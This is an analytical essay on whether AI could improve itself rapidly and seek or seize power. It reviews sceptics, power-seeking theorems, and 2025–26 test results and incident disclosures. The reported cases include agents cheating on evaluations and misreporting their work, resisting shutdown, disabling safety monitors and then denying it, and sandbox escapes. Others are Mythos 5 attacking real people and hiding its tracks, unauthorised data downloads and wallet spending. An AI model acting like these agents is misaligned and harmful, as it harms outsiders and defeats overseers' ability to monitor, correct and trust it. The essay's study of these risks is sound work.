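Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 US-approved drugs, but in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He also cites economists who found that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so manufacturers kept up the pace of improvement only by spending vastly more. He argues that machine researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

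He is right that each doubling takes more research than the last, but the model already includes this. Even with r = 2, the research needed rises by 41 percent each time. The doublings still speed up because each one improves the researchers by more than 41 percent.

Thorstad's own example gives a high value of r. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was roughly 5. If chips had done the research, a chip with twice as many transistors would have needed to be only about 15 percent better at research to keep up the pace.

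Thorstad has a stronger case for doubting that it would have been even that much better. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

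However, that evidence depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody has a scale for research ability that would show whether to measure progress in points or in odds.

Thorstad also finds the evidence for sustained growth weak. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by suggesting that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom wrongly treated Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every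 two years or so, as the result of roughly constant effort.

Accelerating growth also has a poor record of continuing. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population, which had been growing ever faster, and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was a little over eight billion when that date passed three weeks ago.

But growth can still go a long way before it levels off. Suppose that r is 2 for the first five doublings, and that ideas then become so scarce that each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The software becomes 32 times better in 34 months, and the next three doublings take six months, a year and two years. Thorstad says that ideas becoming harder to find may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. He disputes claims of growth by several orders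 of magnitude, and he makes a good case that nobody has shown such growth to be likely. But a smaller jump might still be dangerous.

Estimates of r for real software fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and a higher figure for image recognition. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, with a first doubling of 12 months, software would take more than six years to become a thousand times better. At 0.4, it would practically never get there. These estimates are shaky because nobody records research effort directly, so analysts have to infer it from things like the number of people working on a problem.

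### Waiting for the chips

A single slow step can hold up everything else. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and the arithmetic is simple. If w is the share of the work that nobody can speed up, and everything else goes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

If researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments to finish, AI can make the whole process at most ten times faster, however much it speeds up the thinking, and if they spend half their time waiting, it can at most double the pace.

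The slow step in AI research is likely to be computing. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which ties up expensive chips for days or weeks. Thorstad adds that more chips require mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Davidson replies that able researchers need less computing power for each discovery. They can test ideas on smaller models, choose better experiments and stop hopeless ones early. More efficient software also lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Whether this is enough depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power.

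In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research staff and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis, the two replaced each other easily, which would allow rapid self-improvement. The other version accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, and there the two hardly replaced each other at all. The data therefore support either side, depending on whether discoveries made on small models still hold on huge ones.

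### Chollet: intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the engineer who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, thinks the idea of a mind improving itself is wrong. In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, so it can't grow in a brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well, and a gifted child without other people would not learn to speak. Most of what makes us capable is outside our heads, in books, instruments and other people.

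Chollet argued that better brains would soon be limited by their surroundings. He said that people with exceptional IQs mostly lead ordinary lives, and that no single person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, a task a whole civilisation is working on. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and discover more. Yet he judged that it advances at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists has risen exponentially.

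Yudkowsky answered him within days. He noted that brains developed for life on the savannah also enabled humans to reach the Moon, while chimpanzees in the same surroundings made no such advance. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that started with only the rules and learned without any human games. People had been refining their knowledge of Go for well over two thousand years, but after three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

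Go supports Yudkowsky's side because a computer can contain the game's whole environment. Chollet's argument is most convincing for fields like medicine, where researchers depend on patients, laboratories and time. AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, so software can carry them out unaided, and the relevant culture consists largely of papers and code that models have already been trained on. The part of the environment that matters most is the chips, so Chollet's objection largely becomes the dispute about computing. His point about science has the same weakness as Thorstad's point about drugs, because the scientists' own brains did not improve along the way.

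### Can AI do the research yet?

The argument needs machines that can do research on AI, not merely help with it. In 2026, several groups tested whether they can.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by Epoch AI of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper on this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, a good existing method to beat and no internet access.

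Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol reached 35 percent on a more generous count, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from older work that Sol had already learned. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

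Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper, so they no longer had to invent anything. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are still obstacles.

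This was only one task, and it was hard. Epoch AI compared the models with a published success, but most human attempts to invent a training method also fail. A fairer comparison would be with several human teams that had the same budget and, like the models, had not seen the paper. The misleading write-ups are perhaps the worse result, because a company that has to check every claim by hand saves much less time.

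Most earlier tests of AI agents used narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify, but much research isn't like that, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. So in July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open-ended research. The researchers gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers that others had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and then asked the papers' own authors to grade the results.

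According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional credit for graphics chips, and web access. They read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers without human help. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had trouble deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and recognising when a line of work was no longer worth pursuing. Neither spent even half its budget. One agent reviewed drafts of its own paper ten times and never recommended acceptance, but submitted the paper anyway.

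Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been harder to please because they had spent months answering the same questions their own way. But unsympathetic grading doesn't explain the problem of an agent rejecting its own draft ten times and still carrying on.

Agents do better when someone else has defined success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that an OpenAI researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to carry out the later stages of another model's training. Sol had to find the settings, choose the chips, start the run and check that it was working. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this. Even so, METR (2026) judged in June that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR could not measure the model's abilities properly because Sol cheated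 on several of the longest and most informative tasks, leaving no valid attempts at those tasks.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes between shallow improvements and deep ones, and two results fit this distinction. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people contributed Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's numbers during training, which cut the time by 21 percent. On a different problem, an AI system called TTT-Discover made a routine used in AlphaFold run more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task said the system's strategy resembled that of the best humans, "but executed better". If AI can find only shallow improvements, it will eventually run out of them, and further progress will depend on people finding deep ones.

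### The speed-up at Anthropic

A company can speed up its research without automating all of it. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October trying to find out by how much. In their November report, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process Good described).

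The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the present speed-up to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. Most of that came from AI assisting human researchers.

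In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, as one would expect from the bottleneck formula.

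METR's own figure may overstate the general improvement, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check, where agents do best. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. And capabilities can accelerate for reasons other than AI improving itself. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new technique could have had the same effect whether people or AI discovered it.

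In November, the AI Futures Project nevertheless moved its forecasts much earlier, citing the doubling at Anthropic as the main evidence. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its August post, had reported that its timelines had hardly changed. In Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra also agrees with a sceptic of the report that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

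In an explosion, software would keep improving faster and faster on the same amount of computing. A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that this has begun. If AI assistance made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive, progress would speed up even with r at 0.5, but it would then slow again as ideas became harder to find, unless the company added more people or chips. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the visit and were not confident of their conclusion.

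METR's researchers saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, computing and staff numbers, from which one could roughly estimate r for one company. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

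## Whether intelligent machines would seek and win power

Fast improvement would make machines more capable, but wouldn't by itself give them a reason to use that capability against people. A takeover also requires machines to seek power (the fourth of the five claims) and to get it (the fifth). Several sceptics reject the fourth claim outright.

### No will, no instincts, no goals

Landgrebe and Smith hold that only a being with a will can seek power. Simon ended his review of their book, on Philosophie.ch, by saying that he was still afraid. In their reply to him, they accept that chimpanzees and computers both outperform us at many tasks, but say that chimpanzees have a will and computers can never have one. If seeking power means wanting it as a person does, they may be right. But things without a will can still do enormous harm, as the smallpox virus did when it killed some 300 million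 people in the twentieth century.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that the fear of power-seeking machines confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, whatever that end is. He says people often want to dominate each other because their intelligence came from natural selection, which is a competition, and machines have no such history. Bostrom agrees that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and he concludes that a very intelligent machine need not care about human welfare. He and Pinker disagree about whether a machine with a harmless goal and no competitive instincts could still end up competing with us.

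In Jacobin, Seymour objects to the word "goal". He describes an LLM as a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it and does not actively persist over time. Researchers say it has goals because this assumption lets them predict its behaviour well in the cases they have tested. Seymour accuses believers in Bostrom's theory of then treating this description as a cause inside the machine that can generate further goals, such as survival and control of resources.

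### The chess program that takes your queen

A chess program has no will or instinct for dominance, yet it reliably takes its opponent's pieces. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It was rewarded only for the result of each game, and nobody told it that a queen was worth more than a pawn. In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik estimated the value of each piece from AlphaZero's play. If a pawn counts as 1, a knight was worth about 3, a rook 5.6 and a queen 9.5, close to the values in beginners' books. Pieces help to win nearly any game, so a program trained only to win learned to take them and to protect its own.

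This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same means. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot, unless people designed it very carefully, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each would help it play more and better chess. Bostrom's list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, inventing better technology and gathering resources.

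Ordinary chess programs do none of this because they can only make chess moves. LLM agents have more options. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told agents to beat a much stronger chess program on a computer that the agents could also control. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 percent of its runs and succeeded in 6 percent.

Seymour could say that this is still only an observed regularity, but his comparison with a thermostat fails here. A thermostat keeps sending the same signal when the radiator is blocked, while an agent that meets an obstacle tries something else, which is all the instrumental argument assumes. His doubt is more persuasive about how far the regularity extends, since a system that cheats to win one game may lack the ability or disposition to carry out a plan over several years.

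### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds an account of how companies train AI. Arc describes the book as the culmination of Yudkowsky's life's work and an attempt to give his predictions a more mainstream face. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies grow AI systems and don't design them part by part, so nobody knows what aims a finished system has.
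2. Training on hard tasks favours systems that keep finding ways round obstacles, which amounts to behaving as if they wanted something.
3. What they come to pursue will match their trainers' intentions only roughly, and the mismatch will grow in conditions unlike training.
4. Almost any such aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference.
5. A superintelligence with such an aim would defeat us, and we would die as a side effect.

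The book illustrates the second step with a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1. The model had to retrieve a secret from a server that the testers had failed to start. o1 found a way to start the server and make it return the secret. For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it gave us a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, but we then invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives.

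That comparison is the weakest part of the case. Nothing checked and corrected the results of evolution, whereas companies test their models and retrain them. LLMs also learn what people value from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system may learn what we value without pursuing it. They add that the decisive test comes only when a system is strong enough to win, and that engineers who fail it will not get another attempt. They compare this to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch.

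The reply is a good argument against relying on present tests, but it doesn't show how far a system's aims will differ from ours. A system whose aims differed a little might want a slightly different world that still had people in it. The certainty in the title would be justified only if we knew that even small errors in training lead to extinction, and nobody has shown this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

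Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the fourth step a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible goals. A simple case conveys the idea. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We give each of the four outcomes a random value from the same range. The best outcome then requires staying on with probability

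3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99 percent. The theorems extend this to many larger problems in which one choice leads to relabelled versions of all the outcomes another choice offers, plus others. For most ways of assigning values to the outcomes, the best plan keeps more options open, which usually means not being switched off. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that don't plan perfectly.

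The mathematics is sound, but Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that it falls well short of proving the conclusion people draw from it. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third describes a catastrophe, since an agent that merely avoids shutdown has not disempowered anybody.

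Counting possible goals is also a poor guide to which ones a company will produce. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not, because authors don't choose letters at random. Turner himself has warned that optimal plans are a poor guide to what training produces. Even granting that goals might be random, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found only some of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. His agents were biased towards keeping their present desires and having more choices later, but he found no general bias towards gathering resources or improving themselves.

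### The July test and the October analysis

Experiments can show what trained systems do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

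In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the work carried over between runs even though, as Seymour says, the model did not change.

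AISI had made this easier by giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. The programmer Simon Willison thought the outcome entirely unsurprising under such settings. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

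Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to test whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. They edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often said that attacking would harm a real person, and it frequently attacked anyway. In its written reasoning, it often concluded for unsound reasons that the target was simulated, and it never erred toward concluding that the target was real.

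In the replays the target really was simulated, so the model reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning, and it may have detected the simulation in ways it did not state. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of failure, which seems right because the people in July were real. The result also bears on another of Pinker's arguments, that a machine brilliant enough to take over would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand what people want. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the attack but went ahead anyway.

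Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats the conduct as severe dishonesty. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. This gap suggests that the settings alone don't explain the behaviour. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much they improved.

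### What the companies have disclosed

In September, OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaving agents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had listed 19, most of them from May or June (Financiarul, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*). A model asked to find public information got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and did not tell its evaluators. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent from it, reasoning that somebody would probably steal the money anyway. OpenAI rated two of the cases critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

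In two October cases, agents interfered with the monitoring. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, also turned off the alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* quotes OpenAI as saying that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

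Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models, all during tests by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity found no other cases as serious. Serious incidents therefore seem rare, although most of those records probably come from tasks that offered little opportunity for a break-in, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

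### Unwanted goals or badly secured tests?

Seymour takes a deflationary view of the attack on Hugging Face, the summer's best-known case. In Internazionale's summary of Seymour's view, people connected the programs to tools, loosened the restrictions on them and got what they had set the programs up to do. Leigh Phillips, writing in the same magazine two days later, thinks the left should take the danger seriously. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that the agents had explicit orders to stay off the web, and that they coordinated with each other and tried to cover their tracks.

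Researchers can test these readings by removing the ambiguity and seeing whether the behaviour stops. In 2025, Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 had prevented its computer from shutting down in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish a set of problems. Two Google DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with an instruction that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the model complied every time. Conflicting instructions therefore explained much of the apparent self-preservation in that case. However, Palisade later found that some models still interfered after clearer instructions, and clarification made no difference in AISI's replays.

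One of OpenAI's cases is also hard to explain by the assigned task. An agent that knew it was barred from the web found a way to reach it, and kept developing this method after finding another way to answer, and even after the task was over. Yoshua Bengio suggests that such habits come from training. If the software that scores an agent's work doesn't detect successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. An agent trained this way would be repeating what had been rewarded, rather than rebelling or simply doing its job.

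NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI is still trying to find out whether the models in its October cases were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

None of these incidents shows an agent pursuing power for its own sake or over a long period. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research. But Omohundro expected trouble from machines with ordinary tasks and no secret ambition, and the agents in these incidents acquired access, accounts and money because these were useful for their tasks. Agents could therefore be quite dangerous even if Seymour's reading is right. That reading implies that people can prevent such behaviour by securing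 the settings where agents work, which will work only if security improves as fast as the agents do.

### Intelligence is not power

Machines that sought power would still have to take it from people, companies and governments. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in control. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, yet better tools and institutions have made us vastly more powerful than our ancestors. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to its users' power.

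Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to rebuild their factories around it. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious, because a program that many in America used to predict sepsis missed two thirds of cases in an independent test. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in lesser jobs, so a machine that made paper clips without regard for anything else would fail in those jobs long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They also point out that defenders, such as software companies, can use AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and can restrict and monitor what each system can reach.

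In a follow-up that September, they noted that almost a year after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users were using them on a given day. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with some of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing rather than what a very capable machine could do.

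Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't restrain the companies that build the models. OpenAI's agents could remove their own monitors in October because they were already writing code inside the company. The AI used for defence also has faults. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's false justifications made it look harmless. The company says its internal systems as a whole would have caught it. In another OpenAI case, a model assigned to check an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports about the results.

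### Electricity, chips and labour

Machines also depend on us physically. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists their needs as electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks and technicians. In most scenarios, cutting the power or disconnecting the network would stop the machine. A true superintelligence might recognise that destroying its support system would be self-defeating.

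Machines' dependence on people is a good argument against human extinction for the near future, since no robots can yet run a chip factory and the mines that supply it. It is a weaker argument against machine rule, because rulers can depend on the people they rule, as kings have always depended on farmers. A machine that understood its dependence would have a reason to keep people alive and working, and to avoid open conflict until it needed them less.

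Shutting down a runaway model would also require knowing where it was running. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it is much harder. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips, and a runaway copy would have to find hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware that nobody was watching. The model would be in a stronger position inside a data centre, where a company with 130,000 such chips could run 10,000 copies at once, all with the same skills and none needing sleep.

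### Persuasion, break-ins and willing helpers

Live Science considers influence over people a more likely route to control than killer robots. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so the prediction may still be right, but it looks less likely than it did in 2025.

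Cyber ability has grown even faster. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had no active defenders. Real networks often have active defenders, who can use the same models.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what Spanish guns would do. The comparison leaves out that the Spanish could not have won with their weapons alone. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. A machine might likewise need human helpers, and some people would volunteer. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown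 attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The model had not planned any of this, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

Numbers matter here too. In July one careful maintainer was enough to stop an agent. If each such attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is

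1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With 10,000 independent attempts, at least one success would be almost certain, but real attempts are not independent, because people who catch one warn others. AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing the problem, though by then the agents had been active for three days. One success would also fall far short of ruling a country, since a machine that took control would have to keep it after people noticed.

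## How machines could come to rule without a takeover

People could hand over control to machines themselves, a little at a time, without any takeover to notice. Fjelland raised this possibility in his 2024 reply to Landgrebe and Smith. He accepts their case that computers will never acquire general intelligence, but not their conclusion that machines will never rule the world. He worries that people will trust machines too much, lose the skills they need to do without them, and come to regard each new technology as inevitable. He doesn't expect a revolt like the one in *R.U.R.*

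As an example of that last attitude, he cites Kevin Kelly, the first editor of *Wired*, who wrote that technological progress is inevitable and that we have a moral obligation to increase it. Fjelland thinks this belief is false, but because many leading people in Silicon Valley share it, machines may acquire power that nobody decided to give them. Landgrebe and Smith, who expect new occupations to replace the lost ones, spend little more than half a page on how AI will change the world, and Fjelland suggests deleting the page.

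He also asks whether ruling the world requires general intelligence, given some recent politicians. People do defer to machines that lack it. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting program that wrongly showed money missing. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise.

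### Skills that people stop practising

Fjelland calls the decline of unpractised skills the "degeneration effect". His main example, taken from the writer Nicholas Carr, is the crash of a flight from Newark to Buffalo on 12 February 2009, which he misdates to 1989. The plane was slowing on autopilot when a warning signalled that it was about to stall, or lose lift, and the autopilot switched off. The captain should have lowered the nose to gain speed, but he pulled it up. The plane stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and a man inside.

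The case supports Fjelland's argument less than he thinks. American investigators blamed the captain's reaction, but they also found that he had failed several flying tests and had never built a good foundation in instrument flying. He couldn't lose a skill he had never properly learned, though the autopilot may have helped to hide the weakness.

Studies of doctors provide better evidence, because researchers can compare doctors' work before and after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still performed many examinations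 without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season or a change in the patients could also explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

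A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers took it away.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
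| 6 experienced, Norway | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom performed only a few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

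Even if doctors do lose skill, patients need not be harmed while the AI is working. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Fjelland accepts similar trade-offs in other cases, and thinks that having a computer in your pocket is well worth forgetting the list of American presidents. Patients are at risk when the AI fails and nobody present is skilled enough to notice. A doctor in that position still has the authority to overrule the AI, but has no good basis for deciding when to do so.

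### When institutions no longer need people

Institutions depend on people too, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that we would miss this dependence if it went. They take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but their scenario involves no sudden leap in ability and no machines plotting against us. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
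2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Each system affects the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to shape laws and public opinion.
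6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

A government that needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined all its followers would once have died out with them, but machines could keep spreading it.

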